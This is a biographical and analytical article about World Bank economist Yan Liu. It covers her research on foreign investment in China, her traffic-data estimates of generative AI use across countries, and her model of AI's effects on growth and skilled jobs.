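# Yan Liu: World Bank economist of digital technology and AI adoption

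## Who is Yan Liu, and what came before the work on AI?

Yan Liu is a senior economist at the World Bank, the Washington institution that lends to developing countries and advises their governments. She studies how digital technology spreads between countries and how it affects firms and jobs. She is known mainly for her work on generative AI, which produces text, images, video or code on request, as ChatGPT does. In 2024 she and a colleague, He Wang, used website traffic data to publish an early estimate of how much people in different countries use generative AI. Two years earlier she was still publishing on foreign investment in China.

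### Education and posts

Liu earned a B.A. and a Ph.D. in economics at Peking University, according to her author page on VoxChina, a site for research about the Chinese economy. She joined the World Bank in 2018 as a Young Professional, according to her staff profile there. The Bank's Young Professionals Program recruits people with postgraduate degrees who are early in their careers.

In August 2021 she was an economist in the Finance, Competitiveness and Innovation Global Practice, which dealt with finance, private business and investment. A global practice is a pool of specialists in one subject who work on projects in many countries. By May 2024, when the World Bank (2024) advertised an online seminar she was giving for an audience in Japan, she was a senior economist in the Digital Development Global Practice. She had probably changed subject well before then, since the long report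 she presented at the seminar had come out in March.

Sources give different names for Liu's later units. Her staff profile places her in the Digital Transformation Vice Presidency, where she leads the Analytics and Research Unit. A 2026 profile, also headed *Yan Liu*, places her in the "Digital and AI Vertical", a name the World Bank (2026) was using on its own site by February of that year. These seem to be successive names for the Bank's digital department, not new jobs, and the department seems to have risen in rank when it became a vice presidency. The World Bank's *He Wang*, the profile of her co-author, also seems to use "Digital Vice Presidency" and "Digital and AI Vertical" for the same employer within the Bank. Liu's only real change of field was from investment to digital technology.

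Christine Zhenwei Qiang made the same move. Qiang joined the Bank in 1998 and has a doctorate in economics and a master's degree in computer science and engineering, both from Johns Hopkins University. According to the World Bank's profile of her, she managed several investment units before she became the global director for digital transformation. She had already worked on digital technology as lead economist in the policy division of the Bank's old department for information technology. Qiang and Liu wrote a book together on investment, and Qiang later oversaw the first big digital report that Liu led. They worked together in both departments, but it is not certain that Liu followed Qiang from one to the other.

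### What foreign firms did to Chinese ones

Foreign direct investment (FDI) is investment by a company in a business that it controls or partly controls in another country. It includes a carmaker building a plant abroad, but not a pension fund buying a few foreign shares. Governments of poorer countries try to attract FDI partly for the technology that comes with it, but it is less clear whether local firms learn from it. Engineers may leave the foreign plant and take their knowledge to local firms, but a strong foreign rival may also take so much of the market that local firms give up on research.

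Liu and Wang (2021), in *The Impact of FDI on Domestic Firm Innovation*, looked for the answer in the patent applications of all manufacturing firms in China with yearly sales above 5 million yuan, from 1998 to 2007. (This Wang is Xuan Wang, then at the University of Michigan, not He Wang.) Such data are hard to interpret because foreign companies choose where to invest. If they prefer industries that are already inventive, FDI and patents will rise together even if neither affects the other.

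Liu and Wang used a change in the law to get around this. In 2002, after joining the World Trade Organization, China relaxed its rules on foreign investment in 112 of its 425 narrowly defined manufacturing industries, and FDI then grew faster in those than in the rest. Liu and Wang compared the change in patenting in the newly opened industries with the change in the others over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Before 2001, patenting in the two groups had followed much the same path, as this method requires. They also used the opening as an "instrument", counting only the part of the rise in FDI that could be predicted from the new rules and leaving out whatever came from foreign firms' own preferences.

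They measured a firm's exposure to FDI by the foreign share of equity in its own industry and, separately, in industries that draw on largely the same fields of technology. When the foreign share in a firm's own industry rose by one percentage point, domestic firms applied for 0.27 percent more invention patents in the same year and 0.53 percent more after three years. For technologically close industries, the effect was almost twice as large in the first year, at 0.52 percent, and it lasted. Supply links between the industries did not explain it. These effects are modest, since a ten-point rise in the foreign share of a firm's own industry would mean about 2.7 percent more applications in the first year.

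Applications for utility models, the Chinese patent for minor improvements, responded more to FDI in the firm's own industry, probably because a competitor's product is easy to imitate. Patent grants and citations also rose, so the increase was not just in the number of applications. FDI in the same industry and city reduced domestic firms' innovation, while FDI in the same industry elsewhere in China raised it. Liu and Wang attributed the local decline to competition.

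The study's weak point is that joining the World Trade Organization changed China's trade as well as its investment rules. Parallel trends before 2001 cannot separate the effects of two changes that both came afterwards. Liu and Wang ran checks meant to rule out trade shocks, which partly addresses the problem.

### From farms to factories and universities

Liu wrote her next paper, about workers, alone. It came out in March 2022 as a Policy Research Working Paper, part of a World Bank series for research in progress by its staff and consultants. The views in it are Liu's, not the Bank's. Several economists publish under the name Yan Liu, but the index EconPapers lists this paper and the earlier one with Xuan Wang under the same author number.

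In *Does Foreign Direct Investment Catalyze Local Structural Transformation and Human Capital Accumulation?*, Liu (2022) followed Chinese cities from 1990 to 2005 to see whether those that received more FDI in manufacturing went through structural transformation faster. Structural transformation is the movement of workers and output from farming to factories and services as an economy develops. Here too, the effect of investment is hard to isolate, because investors prefer cities with good ports and capable governments, and such cities would probably have grown anyway.

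Her solution combined two facts that did not depend on which cities investors preferred. China loosened its rules for some branches of manufacturing more than for others, and each city started out with its own mix of branches. Suppose electronics makes up 40 percent of manufacturing in one city and 5 percent in another, and the government opens electronics to foreigners. The first city can expect far more new FDI than the second, for a reason unrelated to how well either city is run. In the usual version of this design, the economist predicts a city's FDI by multiplying each branch's initial share in the city by the national inflow into that branch and adding up the results. The economist then compares cities with high predictions to cities with low ones.

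Liu found that FDI in manufacturing greatly sped up the shift out of farming. Foreign firms gave cities access to the world market, which increased demand for labor and drew surplus farm workers into factories and services. Enrollment in high schools and universities also rose, even though new factories can tempt teenagers to leave school for a wage. Liu attributes the rise to foreign firms paying a higher premium for skilled workers, which pushed up the premium across the local market, so staying in school paid better. The same mechanism widens the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

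FDI that came to produce for export accounted for most of the movement out of farming, while FDI that came to sell to Chinese customers had a much larger effect on college enrollment. This is probably because export plants of that period needed many assembly-line workers and often left design and marketing abroad, whereas companies selling in China needed people there to adapt products, run branches and deal with customers. High-skill FDI also raised college enrollment more than low-skill FDI did, which is consistent with this explanation.

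The design is valid only if a city's original mix of industries affected its later growth solely through FDI. That is a strong assumption for China in those fifteen years, when the state was also closing or selling many of its own firms and migration was becoming easier. Still, a separate team reported similar results in VoxChina's *Can Foreign Direct Investment Boost Social Mobility?* They found that exposure to FDI in China made people more likely to finish college or university, had no significant effect on dropping out, and sped the move of labor out of agriculture.

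### A book on global value chains

Liu also co-wrote *An Investment Perspective on Global Value Chains* (Qiang, Liu and Steenbergen, 2021). In a global value chain, firms in several countries each do a narrow part of the production. One country might make a phone's chips and another assemble the phone, and a country no longer needs a complete car industry to export car parts. The book argued that multinational corporations build most of these chains by deciding where to invest, and that local firms in poorer countries can learn from the multinationals as suppliers, partners or competitors.

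China is again their main example. It opened further to FDI in 1992, and by 2001 about 400 of the world's 500 largest multinationals had entered. Its exports of knowledge-intensive goods, such as electronics and cars, grew by 700 percent between 2001 and 2010. Countries at the center of the world's investment network also tend to be at the center of its value chains, and the investment links often come first. This is weaker evidence than the two papers on China provide. A large market or a decent legal system would both attract foreign investors and help exporters, so a correlation between the two networks doesn't show whether the investment itself helped exporters.

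The book also has six case studies, from horticulture in Kenya to tourism in Mauritius, including one on digital business in South Korea, India and China. In *Foreign direct investment can help global value chain integration*, a blog post on the book, Qiang and Liu described how the governments of these three countries encouraged their leading technology firms to invest abroad, where they acquired technology and found new markets. Fifteen of the hundred largest multinationals in information and communication technology came from these countries.

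### The Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023

Liu's first large project in her new field was the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023* (2024). It is a flagship report, a major publication that a staff team writes and the Bank issues in its own name, so its title page lists no authors. The acknowledgments list Liu as the leader of the team, under Qiang's guidance, and as one of nine members of the core group. The World Bank (2024) launched the report on March 5, 2024 as the first of a yearly series, although the next edition, also led by Liu, is dated 2025.

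The purpose was to bring together data on internet access, prices, data centers, technology jobs and firms' use of software. These data came from many sources with different definitions, and were scarcest for poor countries. Liu's team covered both the production of digital technology and its adoption, meaning its use by people or firms. They reported most results by income group, the Bank's division of economies into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income.

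The world gained 1.5 billion internet users between 2018 and 2022, bringing the total to 5.3 billion, or two-thirds of humanity, but only one person in four was online in low-income countries. Differences in use were far larger than differences in access. Median fixed-broadband traffic per person was more than 1,700 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. Missing lines explain only part of that gap. High-income countries had over 30 fixed subscriptions per 100 people and low-income countries had 0.5, a ratio of about 60, so a typical line in a high-income country must also carry much more traffic. Cost is one obstacle, since the median price of a fixed connection in low-income countries was a third of monthly income.

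Worldwide employment in IT services grew from 8 million in 2000 to 32 million in 2022, and exports of these services rose by 12 percent a year from 2010. The team saw this as a way for developing countries to grow through exports without relying on factories alone. But in lower-middle-income countries, IT services made up no larger a share of other industries' inputs in 2020 than in 2000, while in richer countries that share almost doubled.

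Firms that had invested in digital tools lost only half as much in sales during the pandemic as firms that had not, according to the World Bank's announcement. This finding needs some caution because the team also found that firms with better management before the pandemic were more likely to make such investments, so the comparison is partly between well-run and badly run firms.

For apps, the team used estimates of downloads and usage sold by a company called Apptopia. Surveys of technology use are slow and rare in poor countries, while Apptopia's data cover many countries at once. However, outsiders cannot inspect the company's estimates as they could a public survey. The team found that stricter lockdowns predicted more downloads of business, education, games and health apps, and that some of the effect on time spent in apps lasted a year or more. Between 2015 and 2022, the share of domestic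 apps among the hundred most downloaded rose in 54 of 63 economies. Most apps from low- and middle-income countries had less than 20 percent of their users abroad, whereas four out of five users of American apps lived outside the United States.

The last of the five chapters, "Revolutionary Potential and Huge Uncertainties", is about AI. It first describes large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as a new stage in the technology. It then covers benefits and risks, whether AI will be "a blessing or a curse" for low- and middle-income countries, regulation, and ways to speed up safe adoption. A box presents the views of industry leaders; the team had surveyed companies including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The chapter's two figures show the size of AI models since 1940 and, by gender and income group, AI's potential to automate jobs or assist the people who do them, but not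 who was using AI.

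## How did Yan Liu and He Wang come to measure the use of generative AI?

ChatGPT was little more than a year old at the start of 2024, and there were few good figures on who used it outside rich countries. In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu and Wang (2024) gave several reasons why surveys had not provided them. Surveys are slow and expensive, many run only once, and their questions differ between countries. Respondents have different ideas of what AI is, and may not know that a product they use contains it. Many developing countries cannot afford detailed surveys. Liu and Wang cited a Danish survey in which half of the workers said they used ChatGPT, and an American one in which 23 percent of adults had used it by February 2024, but they knew of nothing as detailed for developing countries. So they turned to website traffic data, which estimate a site's visits and visitors by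 country and month.

He Wang has a bachelor's degree in physics and a Ph.D. in economics from Peking University, where Liu also earned her doctorate. According to his World Bank profile, he worked on migration, labor markets, economic geography and political economy in the Bank's Development Research Group before he moved to its digital department. He was a consultant there when Qiang, Liu and Wang presented the findings on the Bank's blog in *Who on earth is using generative AI?*. He is now an economist.

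Liu and Wang do not explain where they got the idea of using traffic data. It may have come from the *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023*, for which Liu's team had used Apptopia's app data for much the same reason. But they do not mention that work in the paper, so the connection is a guess.

### How the method works

Liu and Wang gathered a long list of AI websites and checked what each one did. They kept only sites built for generative AI, so they left out Microsoft's search engine Bing and the note-taking service Notion, where AI is one feature among many. They then selected the 40 remaining sites with the most traffic in March 2024 and sorted them into chatbots, image tools and video tools.

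Liu and Wang downloaded monthly estimates of website traffic from Semrush, a company that sells them. The estimates run from January 2022 to March 2024 and cover visits from computers and phones, including visits through mobile apps. Semrush collects logs of the pages that a sample of internet users open, and adds data from tracking codes on websites and from web server records. Its software uses unpublished methods to estimate a site's total visits, its number of separate visitors and the length of their visits. It assigns each visit to a country by the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and infers age, sex and education from people's behavior online.

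In the first version, they compared worldwide visits to ChatGPT with Google Trends, an index of how often people search for a word, and the two rose and leveled off together. In a revised version from March 2025, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu and Wang (2025) also compared the two series country by country. When searches for "ChatGPT" in a country rose by 10 percent, Semrush's estimate of visits rose by about 6.4 percent and its estimate of users by about 4.4 percent (elasticities of 0.64 and 0.44). For searches for "AI", the elasticities were only 0.20 and about zero, as one would expect if Semrush's estimates reflected use of ChatGPT and not just general interest in AI. Visits from phones also followed a separate count of app downloads from late 2023.

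These checks support the timing of the estimates more than their size. The country-by-country test looks only at changes within each country, so it cannot show whether Semrush has the right ratio between, for example, India and the United States. Liu and Wang also compared Semrush with its competitor SimilarWeb and found largely similar patterns, but only for sites with more than a million visits a day, a level that only about six of the 40 tools reached in March 2024.

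Liu and Wang ran regressions on twelve months of data from 178 economies to see which kinds of countries used ChatGPT most. A regression estimates how visits vary with one characteristic of a country while holding the others in the calculation constant. When they held only population, internet access and the share of young adults constant, an economy with 1 percent higher GDP per person had about 0.54 percent more visits. When they added broadband, the mix of industries, literacy, digital skills and English, the figure fell to 0.03 percent, too small to tell apart from zero. Rich countries seem to use ChatGPT more because of these other characteristics. English-speaking countries had about 25 percent more ChatGPT visits than otherwise similar countries, but there was no such difference in visits to Google.

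The revised version used visits per internet user instead of total visits. It also used Lasso, a method that drops the characteristics that add little to a prediction. Lasso kept eleven, including internet speed, literacy, English and the share of young adults, and income again made no clear difference after accounting for these. Phone visits were an exception, as poorer countries had more of them per internet user than otherwise similar richer countries.

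Liu and Wang stress that these are all correlations and do not show causes. For example, a country with good English may also have many outsourcing firms whose clients introduced their staff to ChatGPT. Another weakness is that English proficiency scores existed for only 102 of the 179 countries. Liu and Wang predicted the rest from income, population and region, so for many poor countries the English score in the regression partly reflects income.

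### The picture in March 2024

The 40 tools received nearly 3 billion visits in March 2024. ChatGPT received 2.3 billion of these, or 82.5 percent, and Google's Gemini came second with 133 million. Chatbots as a whole accounted for 95 percent. Google itself had about 70 times as many visits as ChatGPT.

Within 16 months of its release, ChatGPT had received visits from 209 of the World Bank's 218 economies. The other nine, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea, had no data. Americans made over 70 percent of the visits at the launch but only 25 percent a month later. By March 2024, middle-income economies accounted for over half of the traffic, and low-income economies for less than 1 percent.

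Liu and Wang called the middle-income share disproportionately high because they compared it with the size of these economies. India's GDP was 14 percent of that of the United States, but Indians made more than half as many visits to generative AI sites as Americans did. Indians still made fewer visits per person, since India has over four times as many people as the United States.

Countries rank very differently by total visits to ChatGPT than by visits per internet user. India came second in total visits, with 260 million against 483 million for the United States. Per internet user, the United States came ninth, with 1.54 visits a month, and India was outside the top 30, where the lowest figure was Portugal's 0.98. Singapore came twenty-ninth in total visits but first per internet user, with 2.67. The Philippines was the only lower-middle-income economy with more than one visit per internet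 user, which Liu and Wang attribute to its large outsourcing industry.

About two-thirds of ChatGPT's users were men, compared with about half of Google's. Traffic fell by roughly 40 percent on weekends, and more than half of it came from computers, so Liu and Wang concluded that people used ChatGPT mainly for work and study.

They also looked for effects on other websites. Traffic to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 15 percent in the month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and was down 30 percent after six months. Grammarly, which corrects English, lost 40 percent of its traffic at once but later recovered as it added its own AI. Traffic to Google showed no clear change. Liu and Wang also asked ChatGPT for 30 verbs that generative AI was likely to affect, and checked whether people searched for them less where ChatGPT use had grown.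 Only "learn" showed a clear decline. This is weak evidence, because a test of 30 words will usually turn up one or two such results by chance.

Finally, visits to ChatGPT had stayed at around 2 billion a month since mid-2023. Liu and Wang suggested that ChatGPT might already have reached a large share of its potential users.

### What the traffic data leave out

Some users connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Liu and Wang thought this mattered only for small economies, especially islands. VPN use may be why the British Virgin Islands ranked third in the world for visits per person of working age.

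China is a much bigger gap in the data, because most of the tools that Semrush relies on work only with Google's search engine, while most people in China use Baidu. Semrush estimated that Ernie Bot, Baidu's chatbot, had 1.5 million visits in March 2024. A month later, Baidu reported more than 200 million users. Liu and Wang left China out of their regressions but kept it in the worldwide totals, which are therefore too low.

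The number of users may be too high, since a person with a laptop and a phone may count as two. For this reason Liu and Wang advised caution about their estimate of 500 million ChatGPT users a month. The data also exclude anyone who uses a model through other software, such as a company's own program or an assistant inside a search engine or a phone. As more products include AI, website visits will make up a smaller share of total use.

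Heiwai Tang, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, discussed the paper at a conference in April 2025. In his slides, *Who is using Gen-AI and what does it mean?* (Tang 2025), he called it "smart, comprehensive, and policy-relevant" but pointed to the missing data on Chinese tools and asked whether there were also popular Korean or Arabic tools that Semrush did not follow. If so, the link between English and AI use could be partly an artifact of omitting tools that people use in other languages. Tang also asked whether women used AI less because of the industries they work in or because they had less chance to learn the skills. Liu and Wang do not seem to have replied in writing, though their next paper included more Chinese tools and a section on local preferences.

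### The 2025 update

Jingyun Huang, of the World Bank and Rice University, joined Liu and Wang for *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, which came out in October 2025. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) extended the list to 60 tools and compared April 2024 with April 2025. Two of the five most visited tools were new. DeepSeek, from China, was second with 296 million visits, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was fifth with 118 million. ChatGPT still had 77 percent of the traffic.

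Visits to ChatGPT rose by 113 percent in the year to April 2025, to 4.5 billion a month, although the first paper had suggested that growth might be over. The number of users grew by 42 percent and visits per user by 50 percent, and the average visit lengthened from 7 to 15 minutes. The new figures also show the earlier plateau, but mainly in the number of users, which had grown by only 3 percent the year before. Existing users were visiting more often even then.

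To compare income groups, Liu and colleagues split visits per internet user into two factors, the share of internet users who use ChatGPT and the number of visits each of those users makes. In high-income countries in April 2025, for example, 24.3 percent of internet users made 8.0 visits each, or 1.95 visits per internet user.

| Income group | Monthly visits per internet user, April 2024 → April 2025 | Share of internet users who use ChatGPT | Monthly visits per ChatGPT user |
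|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.89 → 1.95 | 17.3% → 24.3% | 5.2 → 8.0 |
| Upper-middle | 0.23 → 0.45 | 4.2% → 5.8% | 5.5 → 7.8 |
| Lower-middle | 0.23 → 0.38 | 3.9% → 4.7% | 5.8 → 8.2 |
| Low | 0.02 → 0.08 | 0.3% → 0.7% | 8.7 → 12.4 |

The gap in ChatGPT use between rich and poor countries is almost entirely in the share of people who use it at all. Users visit about equally often in high- and middle-income countries, and more often in low-income ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the few users in the poorest countries are unusually keen, or have no tutor or paid software to use instead. All low-income countries together had only about 0.7 million users, so their figures are probably the least reliable in the table.

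According to this table, an internet user in a high-income country made about 23 times as many visits as one in a low-income country. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page in its online atlas that cites the same paper, gives a ratio of nearly 50 for May 2025. The difference probably comes from another way of averaging across countries, since one month's growth cannot explain it.

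Tools from outside the United States tended to draw most of their users from their home country or region. Le Chat, a French chatbot, got 69 percent of its visits from Europe, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao got over 90 percent of its traffic from China. DeepSeek spread further, and by April 2025 only 20 percent of its traffic came from China. The data on China are still poor, however. Semrush's figures for May 2025 show about as many visits from China to ChatGPT as to DeepSeek, although access to ChatGPT is restricted there. Semrush's sample probably contains too many people who use foreign websites.

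### Why the middle-income share fell

In the first paper, middle-income countries supplied over 50 percent of ChatGPT's traffic. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* puts their share at "more than 40%" for mid-2025. Most of this apparent sharp decline in little more than a year comes from a change in the estimates.

Semrush occasionally revises its methods and recalculates past months. Liu and colleagues therefore downloaded the whole history again in June 2025, and they warn against comparing figures downloaded at different dates. In the new data, the middle-income share was already about 45 percent in April 2024, one month after the period for which the first paper had put it above 50 percent, and it fell to about 43 percent by April 2025. So only about two percentage points of the decline occurred within a single consistent set of figures.

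The figures for single countries show the same pattern. Indonesia had 88 million visits in March 2024 according to the first paper and 46 million in April 2024 according to the second. Viet Nam's figure fell from 55 million to 30 million, while Germany's rose from 68 million to 77 million. Indonesians are unlikely to have halved their use of ChatGPT in a month, so the revision evidently lowered the estimates for several large middle-income countries much more than those for Europe.

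The update also uses a newer version of the Bank's income groups, so traffic from countries that have moved up to the high-income group now counts toward that group. This can explain only a little of the difference, because Russia, the largest country to move up in those years, had less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in March 2024.

Liu and colleagues do not discuss the gap between the two papers, but it affects the first paper's main finding. In the revised figures, high-income countries already accounted for 55 percent of the traffic in April 2024, so middle-income countries did not supply most of it that spring.

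Other researchers cannot easily check this work. According to the World Bank's *README for Reproducibility Packages*, the guide to the files behind the update, the license does not allow the Bank to publish the Semrush data. The code is public, but running it requires a Semrush subscription, and subscribers might now receive different numbers for the same months.

### Publication and newer measurements

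The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming were early to cite the count of 3 billion visits, in the opening lines of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a study based on American surveys. *World Development* published Liu and Wang's first paper in 2026 (volume 199, article 107260), according to the citation in *Who on earth is using Generative AI?* (2026), a university course page from Writing, Rhetoric, and AI. By then the data were almost two years old. *Who on earth has been using generative AI?* (2026), a blog post on the article, called the paper an interesting snapshot but "a bit dated", and Liu and Wang's update had already replaced many of its figures.

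Newer measurements also show uneven use, but they differ on the size of the gap. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) reports that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the "Global South". These shares had risen by 1.8 and 1.0 points in half a year, so this gap was widening too. But the northern share was less than twice the southern one, while Liu and colleagues found a ratio of more than four to one between high- and upper-middle-income countries. Part of the difference is probably because Microsoft counts users of any generative AI product, not only ChatGPT, and many people in China and elsewhere use local tools.

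The comparison also suggests that Semrush counts too many users in some rich countries. It estimated that 75 percent of internet users in Singapore used ChatGPT in April 2025, while Microsoft's figure for all generative AI products, more than half a year later, was 61 percent of working-age people. For the United States, Semrush's revised estimate for April 2024 alone was 24 percent of internet users, about the same as the share of adults who had told the American survey two months earlier that they had ever used ChatGPT. The groups differ slightly, but the share who use it in a single month should be clearly lower than the share who have ever tried it. A likely reason is that people with several devices are counted more than once.

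*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, measures AI use from code instead of website visits. The researchers trained a program to recognize AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, and that the American lead over other countries was shrinking. Liu and colleagues found a growing gap, but the two findings are compatible because they cover different groups. People who publish code on GitHub already have the internet connection, the skills and usually the English that the regressions associate with heavy use, whereas most internet users in poorer countries had not started using ChatGPT.

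## What does Yan Liu expect generative AI to do to growth and skilled jobs?

The traffic studies show who uses generative AI, but not how it affects growth or jobs. Liu addressed those effects in *Generative AI* (September 2024), a theoretical paper she wrote alone. She predicted that AI would add little to growth unless it spread to every part of the economy and led to new kinds of products. She also predicted "premature de-professionalization", in which economies, especially developing ones, become less able to create well-paid jobs in finance, software and similar services.

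She modeled the term on premature de-industrialization. In rich countries, manufacturing employed about 30 percent of workers at its peak. In upper-middle-income countries, the peak was about 20 percent and came when incomes were lower than they had been in rich countries at their peak. In even poorer countries, most people who leave farming go straight into shops, restaurants and personal services, where they have little chance to learn new skills. Some governments now hope to grow by selling services abroad instead, but Liu argues that AI may make this harder too.

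### Four sectors and one kind of worker

Liu's model divides the economy into agriculture, manufacturing, high-skill services and low-skill services. High-skill services are finance and insurance, information and communication technology, and professional, scientific and technical services. All other services count as low-skill. Health care and education are in this group, even though their staff are often highly educated, because these services are hard to export and use less digital technology.

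Labor is the only input, so a sector's output is its number of workers times the output of each. Workers move freely between sectors and all earn the same wage. Two forces move them. As people grow richer, they spend more of their income on services and less on food. And when workers in a sector become more productive, its prices fall and people buy more from it, but not enough to keep all of its workers busy. This second effect depends on Liu's assumption that the sectors are poor substitutes for each other. Cheap software does not replace dinner. (One passage of the paper calls the sectors substitutes, but the equations treat them correctly as complements.)

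The central equation combines the two forces:

growth of a sector's employment share = (ε − σ) × g − (1 − σ) × τ

Here g is the growth of real income and τ is the growth of output per worker in the sector. The income elasticity ε measures how strongly demand for the sector's output responds to income. The elasticity of substitution σ, which Liu assumes to be between 0 and 1, measures how readily people switch between sectors when prices change. The sector's share of employment falls when (1 − σ) × τ is larger than (ε − σ) × g, that is, when productivity grows faster than demand.

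In a hypothetical example, 100 accountants serve 10 clients each, or 1,000 in total, and AI then allows each to serve 15. If lower prices and higher incomes raise the number of clients to 1,200, firms need only 80 accountants, but if the number rises to 1,800, they need 120.

With Liu's main parameters for high-skill services (σ = 0.5, ε = 1.6 and productivity growth of 2 percent a year), the sector's employment share falls once income growth drops below about 0.9 percent a year. If AI raises the sector's productivity growth to 3 percent, the threshold rises to about 1.4 percent. Growth in the model slows over time because workers move into low-skill services, where productivity rises most slowly. The economy therefore reaches the higher threshold sooner, and high-skill services stop gaining workers earlier.

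### What the simulations show

Liu simulated a century in an economy that starts with 90 percent of its workers in agriculture. Without AI, the share of workers in high-skill services rises from 1 percent to a peak of 8 percent in year 60, then slips to 7 percent. Adding AI to the model makes this decline earlier and deeper. Liu then compared three scenarios for an economy without foreign trade.

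| Scenario | What AI changes | Real income in year 100, compared with no AI | Employment share of high-skill services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, pessimistic | Productivity growth rises by half in high-skill services (from 2% to 3% a year) | 2.4% higher | Peaks earlier and much lower |
| Medium-term, neutral | Productivity growth also rises by 5% in agriculture, 10% in manufacturing and 40% in low-skill services | 19% higher | Below the path without AI, but above the pessimistic one |
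| Long-term, optimistic | New products also change what people want: ε for high-skill services rises to 1.7 and σ to 0.6 | 28% higher | Peaks higher, then falls faster |

Liu shows the new employment paths only in charts. Solving her equations for the pessimistic scenario gives an employment share that peaks at about 6.3 percent around year 42 and falls to 4.6 percent in year 100.

In the model, the eventual decline follows from only three assumptions: the sectors are poor substitutes, demand for low-skill services grows faster with income than demand for high-skill services, and productivity in low-skill services grows more slowly. Liu admits that the income elasticity for high-skill services is hard to measure, since most buyers are businesses, which household spending surveys miss. But with her other parameters unchanged, it would have to be above 3.1, instead of the 1.6 she uses, to prevent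 the decline altogether.

The timing depends much more on the numbers chosen for the model. In a variant for a slow-growing poor country, the share of high-skill services is 5 percent after 100 years and still rising. The model also leaves out what firms buy from each other, and Liu acknowledges that this may understate demand for high-skill services. These services employ about 20 percent of workers in the United States, more than twice the simulated peak. Liu attributes part of the difference to exports, but the share reaches only 12.1 percent when she adds steadily growing exports to the model.

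The small effect on growth in the pessimistic scenario also results from the model's structure, because high-skill services are a small part of the simulated economy. Even if those services needed no workers, income in year 100 would be only about 6 percent higher under Liu's equations. The 19 percent in the neutral scenario comes mostly from the faster productivity growth in low-skill services, which Liu assumed rather than estimated. The 28 percent is harder to interpret because the people whose incomes are being compared have different tastes.

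Liu's historical data only partly support the model. They cover 42 countries, mostly from 1950 to the early 2010s. For countries with the same income and population, the manufacturing share was 6.3 percentage points lower in the 2000s than in the 1960s, as premature de-industrialization implies, but the share of high-skill services was 3.1 points higher. Liu argues that digital technology had hardly reached developing countries by then, so the rise in high-skill services may not last. She also fits a curve, using income in dollars, in which the share of high-skill services first rises and then falls with income. But in her regressions that use the logarithm of income and account for population, the share keeps rising.

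### Early and late adopters

Trade changes the result for small countries, which have to accept world prices. If AI makes high-skill services cheaper abroad and local workers do not become more productive, a small country stops producing those services and imports them instead. If the same happens in manufacturing, only farming, mining and low-skill services remain. Liu calls this being trapped as a commodity exporter. A large exporter of high-skill services can keep more people employed in them for a while, but world demand eventually levels off and AI keeps reducing the number of workers needed.

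A small country that adopts AI early may instead gain jobs in high-skill services. Even if it is less productive than the United States, it only needs those services to be cheap enough, relative to its agricultural products, to compete at world prices.

The model gives less support to Liu's warning that living standards in late-adopting countries could fall. She simulated two commodity exporters without AI. Income kept growing in the one where agricultural productivity rose 5 percent a year, but eventually fell in the one where it rose 2 percent, because imports became too expensive. AI would lower the price of some of those imports, and according to Liu's equations, that would make a commodity exporter richer. The danger is greater for a country that already exports high-skill services and loses that business.

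The model also cannot show a loss of well-paid jobs, because everyone in it earns the same wage. Liu bases that part of her argument on pay data. In the United States, for example, average earnings in information, finance and professional services were above $120,000 in 2022. She acknowledges that the model captures little about inequality, and that leaving out capital hides a likely shift of income from workers to owners.

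### The journal version and the advice to adopt AI

A later version of the paper, also titled *Generative AI*, appeared online in the journal *The World Economy* ahead of a numbered issue. Its abstract still distinguishes high-skill from low-skill services and forecasts modest growth, but it drops the earlier warnings of "massive youth underemployment" and declining living standards. According to the abstract, premature de-professionalization is mainly caused by domestic forces, as productivity in high-skill services outpaces demand. Trade now has an "amplifying role", affecting the timing and severity of the decline.

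This order fits the simulations better, since the decline already appears in an economy without trade. But it is harder to reconcile with Liu's advice to developing countries. In *Will Generative AI make good jobs harder to find?*, a World Bank blog post about the 2024 version, Liu and Qiang wrote that developing countries "urgently need to embrace AI". They argued that AI was still increasing demand for high-skill workers, but only temporarily, and that 1.2 billion young people in the Global South would reach working age over the next decade. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, more than a fifth of people under 30 with a postsecondary qualification were already unemployed.

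In the model, quick adoption creates jobs in a small country because it takes customers from other countries. If many countries adopt AI at once, world prices fall and the advantage shrinks. Adoption would still make these countries more productive, but it would not give all of them more office jobs. High-skill services also employ few people, accounting for no more than 3 percent of jobs even in India and the Philippines, which are known for exporting them. The post does not explain how the poorest countries could adopt AI quickly, and in later traffic data, fewer than 1 percent of internet users there used ChatGPT.

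### Evidence from American job postings

Liu later looked for effects on hiring in the United States with He Wang and Shu Yu, another World Bank economist. In *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), they compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using 285 million online job postings from 2018 to mid-2025 collected by the company Lightcast.

Many studies sort occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. Exposure alone does not show whether employers will replace people. University teachers and secretaries both have high exposure, but a university is less likely to replace its teachers. Liu, Wang and Yu therefore added a substitution score, based on features such as responsibility, how serious mistakes would be, how routine the work is and whether it requires being physically present. They compared occupations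 with similar exposure but high or low substitution scores.

Job postings for the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 12 percent relative to the others. The gap grew from 6 percent in the first year to 18 percent in the third. It reached 40 percent in administrative support and 30 percent in professional services.

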